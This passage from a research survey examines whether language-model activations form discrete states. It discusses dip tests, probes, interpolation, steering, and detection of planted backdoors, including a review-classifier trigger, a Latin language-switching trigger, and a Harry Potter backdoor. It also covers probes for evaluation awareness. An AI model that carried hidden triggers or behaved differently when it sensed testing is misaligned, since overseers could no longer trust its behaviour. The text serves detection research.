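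A single mechanism whose score depends on length and format could produce the same three peaks if the dataset contained three common kinds of prompt. The clusters overlap in early layers and separate later, but format differences that add up over layers could also cause this. K-means cannot distinguish the explanations. Rewriting the same request at many lengths would be a better test, because if the score changed smoothly with length, the peaks would come from gaps in the prompt set.

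*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) divides activations at layer 15 into five k-means clusters that correspond to retrieval, computation, reasoning, false premises and narrative. The paper also tests whether its probe merely recognises the category of the prompt. Across 28 factual and false-premise prompts, with partial control for category, the probe's predictions still correlated with their target (correlation 0.425, p = 0.022). Something besides category therefore seems to contribute, but the sample is small, and a correlation within categories can arise without discrete states.

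*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025), a study of a model of 3D shapes, examines the points where the model's response to removing a feature switches from one level to another. When features with little effect on the output were pooled, a smoothed density of these points had two peaks. Each feature alone had only one peak, which came early for some features and late for others. The model doesn't process language, but pooling layers, token positions or subject areas in a language model could also create two peaks that none of them has alone.

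*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate whether a model's activations resemble those produced by tests or by ordinary use. The probe classified 37.04% of prompts in one deception dataset as test-like, 80.59% in another, 94.2% in a third and 100% in a fourth. Violin plots, which show a smoothed density of scores for each dataset, show most of these datasets separated from ordinary instructions. This separation is useful for finding unrealistic tests, but it does not establish whether a model switches between a "test" and a "real" state. Testing prompts that become more realistic in small steps could show whether the scores change abruptly or gradually.

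Training a probe on discrete labels doesn't settle whether a representation is discrete or continuous. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) predicts both a continuous score and a set of discrete tiers from the same text representations. With one embedding model, the continuous predictions explained 79.1% of the variance, and the tier predictions had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 0.715. Both beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. Anyone who had tested only the tiers or only the score might have concluded that the representation had the same form as the labels.

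### Switches inside the network

The values in the final layer of Pythia-160m, a small open model, form two nearly symmetric peaks, which at first glance suggest two states. *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own* follows up the analysis that found these peaks. In other layers and small models, that analysis found one dominant peak with minor peaks in its tails and sometimes on its shoulders. It located the minor peaks by running an automatic peak finder on a smoothed density, with settings the author adjusted by hand, so there is no p-value for them.

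The more serious problem is that the analysis pooled all the entries of the activations into one histogram instead of taking one projection per prompt. If half the entries were always near −1 and the other half always near 1, this histogram would have two peaks even if every prompt produced the same activation. The two peaks in Pythia-160m therefore reflect the coordinates of its final layer and don't show whether prompts fall into two groups.

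*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) looks for switch-like behaviour in individual neurons of GPT-2 Small. The neurons are in the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, and each layer has 3,072 of them. Balogh counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons fire on most tokens, and an eighth fires mainly when those seven don't. Balogh calls this binary routing, in which the eighth neuron marks the tokens that need the MLP's full nonlinear processing.

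The main evidence for a switch is that the on/off values of eight neurons predict which tokens need the most nonlinear processing as well as their exact values do, with an accuracy of 79.2% against 78.8%. This evidence is weak because the target is the top quarter of tokens, so always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, and neither version does much better. Exact values were clearly better at predicting the size of the MLP's output, explaining 36% of its variance compared with 22% for on/off values.

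Balogh's own counts look more like a gradual scale than a switch. Of about 500,000 tokens, 2% have none of the seven usually active neurons firing. The share rises steadily with the number of neurons firing, reaching 29% for six, then falls slightly to 26% for all seven. This distribution has one peak, whereas a switch between "all agree" and "none agree" should produce a second one at or near zero. The effect of removing the MLP also changes gradually. Removal makes the model's next-token prediction 10.1% worse when all seven neurons fire, and this figure rises step by step to 43.3% when none do.

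The eighth neuron is also less exclusive than Balogh's comparison with an if/else rule suggests. When it fires, one of the other seven still fires about 32% of the time, compared with 78% over all tokens. This is a strong tendency, and training must have produced it, because a randomly initialised network doesn't show the same pattern. But switching the eighth neuron off had almost no effect on the model's predictions, and the clean pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large. Balogh suggests that small networks may switch sharply because they lack the capacity for anything smoother.

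A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, normally with a strength for each feature. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) restricted these strengths to 0 and 1. The binary version reconstructed activations less accurately, and substituting its output into the model made next-token predictions worse. Feature strengths evidently carry information beyond whether a feature is on or off.

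The binary features at first seemed easier to interpret, but some fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. Once Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fired, the continuous ones scored slightly better. After further training, however, binary features did better than continuous ones on a test of how well a few features can identify a concept, in three of the four layers tested.

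Even the continuous version keeps only the strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero, so every feature's values include a large spike at exactly zero. Because of this rule, a dip test on those values could reject the hypothesis of a single peak even if the underlying quantity varied smoothly. Researchers should therefore test the values before any are set to zero.

### Regions and curves in activation space

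Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe activation space as a collection of bell-shaped regions instead of a set of directions. Their model is a mixture,

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, Cₖ)

where πₖ is the weight of region k, μₖ its centre and Cₖ its shape, which allows the most variation along ten directions. They fitted such mixtures to 100 million activations from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions collected a single word in varying contexts, and others a broad theme such as films.

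Moving activations towards the centre of one of these regions usually steered the model's output better than adding a feature from a sparse autoencoder. But the researchers chose the number of regions themselves (1,000, 8,000 and 32,000) and did not test for peaks. A mixture with thousands of components can also cover a smooth continuum, so the regions may not be separate modes.

Their results suggest that some of this tiling occurs. Of the 670 regions they examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for instance, belonged to a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The dip test could help show whether there are valleys between such neighbours, if activations from two adjacent regions were projected onto the line between their centres. The test would need activations that were not used to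 fit the centres and were not selected for being close to either one.

A discrete variable also needn't have its own region. Shafran and colleagues tried to locate the information about which answer position a model would choose in a multiple-choice task. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy was about 80% with both the centres of regions and the variation within them, but only 39% with the centres alone. The centres alone were enough for the continent a city is in. A search for clusters could therefore miss a discrete decision that is encoded as a small shift within a larger cluster.

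The strongest observational case for a continuum comes from Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues' *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict the next numbers with about the right mean and spread. They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. In plots of the leading principal components, the activations formed a curve that appeared smooth and continuous.

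A plot of nine means cannot show whether the model represents the mean smoothly, because it contains no data between them. A dip test would not help, since nine well-separated values could produce nine peaks even if the representation were smooth. The probes are better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400, without retraining, and probes for nearby means pointed in similar directions. Neither result would be expected if the model treated the means as unrelated categories. Running the model on lists with means such as 320 and 335 would test the gaps directly.

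They also changed the mean abruptly from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions first became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The activations passed through the space between the regions for the two means. A histogram of the whole run could still have two tall peaks, because most of the activations lie in or near one of those regions.

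## Experiments that plant a second behaviour or push a model between two

Two peaks in a model's activations may reflect two working states or just two kinds of prompt, and observation alone cannot show which. To get closer to an answer, researchers can train a second behaviour into a network, so that they know it exists, or move an activation from one group towards the other and see how the output changes.

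### Backdoors in classifiers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, planted one in a classifier of film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews, labelled them negative and put them in the training data. The trained network labelled positive reviews as negative whenever they carried the signature. The network therefore produces the same output for two different reasons, which makes the backdoor a hidden mode, and the researchers know it is there because they planted it.

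Their detection method, activation clustering, has four steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the activation in its last hidden layer for every training example.
2. Sort the examples by the label the network gives them.
3. Within each label, reduce the activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
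4. Split each label's examples into two groups with k-means.

When planted reviews made up 10% of the negative class, the split separated them perfectly from the genuine ones. The split was also nearly perfect for handwritten digits. Clustering the raw pixels in the same way was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came mostly from what the network had learned.

Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits. The poisoned images were well separated from the rest, but the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from each other. The researchers suspect this is because training never required the network to tell these three digits apart. If so, clear groups in a language model's activations may form mainly where training rewarded a distinction.

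K-means also split the clean classes, in proportions between 50/50 and 70/30, so a further check is needed to tell whether a split is real. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how the new network labelled it. The silhouette score needs less computation. It measures how much closer cases are to their own cluster than to the other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so Chen and colleagues suggested a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15. They also tried the gap statistic, which is the closest of these checks to the dip test because it compares one cluster with two, but it was largely unsuccessful.

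The silhouette scores are low partly because independent component analysis normally rescales all ten components to the same variance. If the groups differ along only one component, the other nine add noise to every distance. By a rough calculation, even perfectly separated groups would then score only about 0.18 when 15% of the samples are poisoned and 0.11 when a third are. A single bell curve cut in half would score about 0.07 by the same calculation.

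This fits the results in *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which tested activation clustering on image classifiers where a third of the infected class was poisoned. Clean and infected classes had similar silhouette scores, between 0.08 and 0.14. On ImageNet photographs, a cut-off of 0.10 flagged about half of the infected classes and nearly 40% of the clean ones. A cut-off of 0.15 flagged at most 3% of the infected classes.

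Their own method, PiDAn, reduces each example to one number. It first removes the leading principal components, which hold about 95% of the variance. It then chooses a list of weights a, one per example, to maximise

aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa, with aᵀa = 1

where the columns of X are the activations and those of P are the removed components. The solution is simpler than it looks. Each weight is proportional to the example's projection onto the direction of greatest variance among those that remain, so PiDAn produces exactly the kind of column that the dip test takes as input.

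Wang and colleagues expect the weights to be "bi-modal" in an infected class, but they don't test for peaks. They fit one bell curve and a mixture of two, and calculate twice the difference in log-likelihood. Across 13 two-class networks, this likelihood-ratio statistic was between 26 and 119 for clean classes and between 360 and 1,104 for infected ones. They describe it as following a chi-square distribution. If it did, the mixture's three extra parameters would make any value above 7.8 significant at the 5% level, and every clean class would count as infected.

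PiDAn avoids this problem by flagging only classes whose ratio is unusually high compared with the other classes in the same network. At the strictest of three thresholds, it flagged 88% to 100% of infected ImageNet classes, depending on the attack, and about 2% of clean ones. Someone studying a language model usually has no comparable set of classes. The method also became less sensitive as poisoned examples became rarer, and at the strictest threshold it missed infected classes when there was one poisoned example for every 20 genuine ones.

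### Planted behaviours in language models

The research group EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer questions accurately when the prompt began with one set of names, such as Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it began with another set, such as Bob. Detectors had to recognise the "Bob" behaviour on harder questions with new names. The best detector that could use the test activations as a group had an average AUROC of 0.94, and the best that judged each case separately had 0.87. The group-based detector scored close to 1 on most datasets, but no method worked consistently on questions about sentiment or on one set of science questions. Activations may not separate even when a model has learned two behaviours.

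For questions about city populations, the two behaviours separated clearly along the first principal component at layer 16. At layer 1, the activations formed strong clusters that didn't match any of the known distinctions (between the behaviours, true and false answers, or easy and hard questions). A dip test at layer 1 could well have rejected a single peak for reasons unrelated to the planted behaviour.

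*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that all activation-based detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger after the model had seen 4,096 fine-tuning examples. As with Kumaran's probe, good detection doesn't guarantee a distribution with two peaks.

A dip test can also miss a planted mode when it is run along the most obvious direction. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger during pretraining that switches the output from English to French. In the middle and later layers, the trigger's signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes languages, and language probes still classified the activations as English. A dip test along that direction would probably have missed the planted mode, even though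 the activations carried its signal in another direction.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated text. An AI agent given the average difference in activations was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning removed most of this difference. The difference is a constant shift, so it does not change the dip, but it suggests that these models overfit their narrow training data.

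None of these studies used a peak test. Activation clustering assumes two clusters, and PiDAn compares the fit of one bell curve with that of two. Most of EleutherAI's detectors measure how unusual an activation is compared with trusted examples, though one fits two bell curves. A useful next experiment would be to run the dip test on held-out activations from a model with a planted behaviour, varying the share of prompts that contain the trigger. Researchers would then know the right answer and the size of the smaller group.

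### How rare a behaviour the test can detect

A behaviour that appears in 1% of cases can contribute a dip of at most 0.005, half the behaviour's share of the cases. That is less than half the critical value for 2,000 cases, so the test would miss 20 triggered prompts among 2,000 however far they lay from the rest.

| Share of cases with the behaviour | Largest possible dip | Cases at which the 5% critical value is that low |
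|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 450 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 1.2 million |

These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume that the groups have no spread and don't overlap. For two bell curves 10 standard deviations apart, with 1% of cases in the smaller one, the dip is about 0.0025, and detecting it requires roughly 46,000 cases.

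A simple check for outliers would find such a group. If the other 1,980 projections followed a bell curve, even a single case 10 standard deviations away would stand out. The dip test is therefore poorly suited to rare behaviours whose projections lie far from the rest, even though these are the easiest to detect with other methods.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead compares prompts by topic to look for a backdoor that responds to obsessive prompts about Harry Potter. It divides the evaluation prompts into 518 groups of ten and scores each group by how unusual its activations are. The relevant topic's score entered the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts without the trigger. One group is 0.19% of the prompts, so it could contribute a dip of at most 0.001, and a pooled dip test would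 need about 320,000 prompts to have a chance of detecting it.

### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

Any histogram depends on the prompt set to supply intermediate cases. Interpolation avoids this problem because the researcher creates those cases directly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, started with pairs of prompts that differed only in their last word. They recorded the activations A and B at that word after the first layer, then ran the rest of the network on 50 blends of the two:

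h(α) = A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1

For each blend, Janiak and colleagues measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from its value for the first prompt, as a fraction of the distance it moved at α = 1. When one prompt ended in "very" and the other in "in", this fraction barely changed as α increased, then jumped and levelled off. When the endings were "mist" and "dust", it rose almost linearly. They concluded that activation space contains stable regions, within which small changes barely affect the output.

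A straight line would have a slope of 1 throughout. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of book excerpts whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while those above 10 ended in different tokens. Many of the low-slope excerpts had little in common except a final "the" or a comma, though Janiak and colleagues take the result as support for regions based on meaning. After one layer, the activation at the last position probably still reflects mainly the last token. A and B would then be close together when the excerpts share that token, and almost any smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance.

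The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, and randomly initialised networks produced nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, except Gemma. But *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models by rotating activations instead of blending them.

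They also compared pushes along a single meaningful direction, such as wealth or gender, with pushes along mixtures of two. The models were slightly more sensitive to the single directions. They summarised the effect with an exponent, which was about 2.3 for meaningful directions and 2 for random directions and principal components. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone would need for the same effect.

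*Activation plateaus* traces the jumps in GPT-2 Large mainly to the MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Each successive layer also flattened the two ends of the curve and sharpened the transition between them, so how abrupt a transition looks depends on how many layers lie between the push and the measurement. The same signal could vary smoothly at one layer and form two groups several layers later, so a dip test at a single layer cannot show whether the signal forms two groups elsewhere in the model.

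In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how quickly the output changed. The output changed slowly near each natural activation and quickly at a barrier between them. Synthetic activations with similar statistics usually had no barrier, and barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model.

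These results mean that any search for behavioural modes needs a control. If most pairs of unrelated activations have a barrier between them, a jump between a committed case and an abstaining one is unsurprising. The control is to interpolate between two committed cases on different questions. Jumps would be evidence about commitment only if they were consistently sharper when the decision changes, or appeared only then.

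### What the shape of the response implies

A jump in behaviour can come from a smooth internal change. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissistic one, while pushing its activations towards or away from that persona. The probability that its next answer matched the persona roughly followed

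p = σ(b + a·m + c·N^(1−γ))

where m is the strength of the push, N is the number of examples, and a, b, c and γ are fitted constants. Predictions from this model had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. The quantity inside the brackets, the log-odds, changes steadily with m, but σ turns a small change near the middle into a large change in behaviour.

Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities helps to distinguish a graded state from a switch. If the log-odds change in a straight line as the push grows, a graded state is enough to explain the behaviour. If the log-odds jump as well as the probabilities, that would be better evidence for a switch, provided the control pairs don't show the same jump. Kumaran's experiment on steering abstention used only one push strength, so it couldn't show how the response changes as the push grows.

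A smooth response is evidence against a switch between the pushed layer and the output, but only if it is smooth for individual prompts, because averaging sharp jumps at different push strengths also gives a smooth curve. Even a smooth response for each prompt cannot rule out a switch in earlier layers, since the push comes after them.

The response might also depend on the starting side. A committed case pushed to the midpoint might still commit, while an abstaining case pushed to the same midpoint still abstains. Physicists call this hysteresis and often take it as a sign of two stable states. In a language model, however, the remaining layers always compute the same output from the same text and activations. If two cases with equal projections behave differently, the cause must be something the push left unchanged, such as the rest of the activation or the earlier text, and the projection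 doesn't fully describe the state.

A state could still sustain itself over several tokens, because each new token's computation draws on the earlier ones. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for refusing and one for complying. When they pushed only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and later tokens landed in that basin without further pushes. A persistent internal state may explain this, but so could the opening words, because an answer that begins like a refusal will usually continue as one. Forcing the same neutral opening words with and without the push would test which explanation is right.

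A model pushed into a behaviour doesn't always stay in it, even while the push is active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, and it sometimes broke off with words such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to its task. It did this at a rate of 3.8%, and smaller models did it less often.

In a more practical test, Finlayson and colleagues used the basins to control a model. They steered English text towards Chinese, choosing a push for each activation that would move it into the neighbouring basin. On web text, the model produced a non-Chinese token 6.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% when every push had the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text the improvement was smaller, from 11.2% to 10.6%. Knowing the basins evidently helps, but a fixed push already achieves most of the effect.

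### When a perfect detector fails to control

Even if a direction separates two behaviours perfectly, pushing a model along it may not switch the model between them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tests this with questions about invented places and people, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onwards, a probe in Gemma 2 2B distinguished 50 such questions from 50 about real entities with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

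The difference of means between the two kinds of question also separated them perfectly. Pushing activations along this direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The direction was almost at right angles to one that promotes words of refusal, with a cosine of −0.06. A second detection direction, built from the model's output weights, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. Pushing along this second direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, so a small cosine with the refusal direction doesn't rule out control over the model's behaviour.

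As a remedy, the paper proposes rotating the second direction 15° towards refusal. On a separate set of harder questions, pushing the model along the rotated direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% for subtle inventions and from 40% to 73% for obvious ones, with one new error on 55 real questions. These figures compare the push with no push, so they show that pushing works but not that the rotation helps. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one, a difference too small to establish a benefit from the rotation.

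The result was different for output format, where one direction both predicted and controlled whether the model would wrap its JSON output in code markers. On 32 simple arithmetic questions, the model always added the markers when the push strength was below 2.5 and never did above 3.5. None of 100 random directions had any effect. This is strong evidence that the direction controls the format, but the same sharp change would occur if the log-odds of adding the markers changed smoothly and crossed zero at a similar strength on every question.

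Evidence is mixed on whether well-separated groups are easier to steer. Braun found a positive relationship, but *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) studied 50 behaviours and found that measures of separation did not predict steering success. Two clear peaks along a direction therefore cannot replace an intervention as a test of whether steering works.

In Gemma 2 2B, the output of a single attention head separated invented entities from real ones perfectly, but it also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* concludes that the signal is "graded, not binary" and tracks the model's familiarity with an entity.
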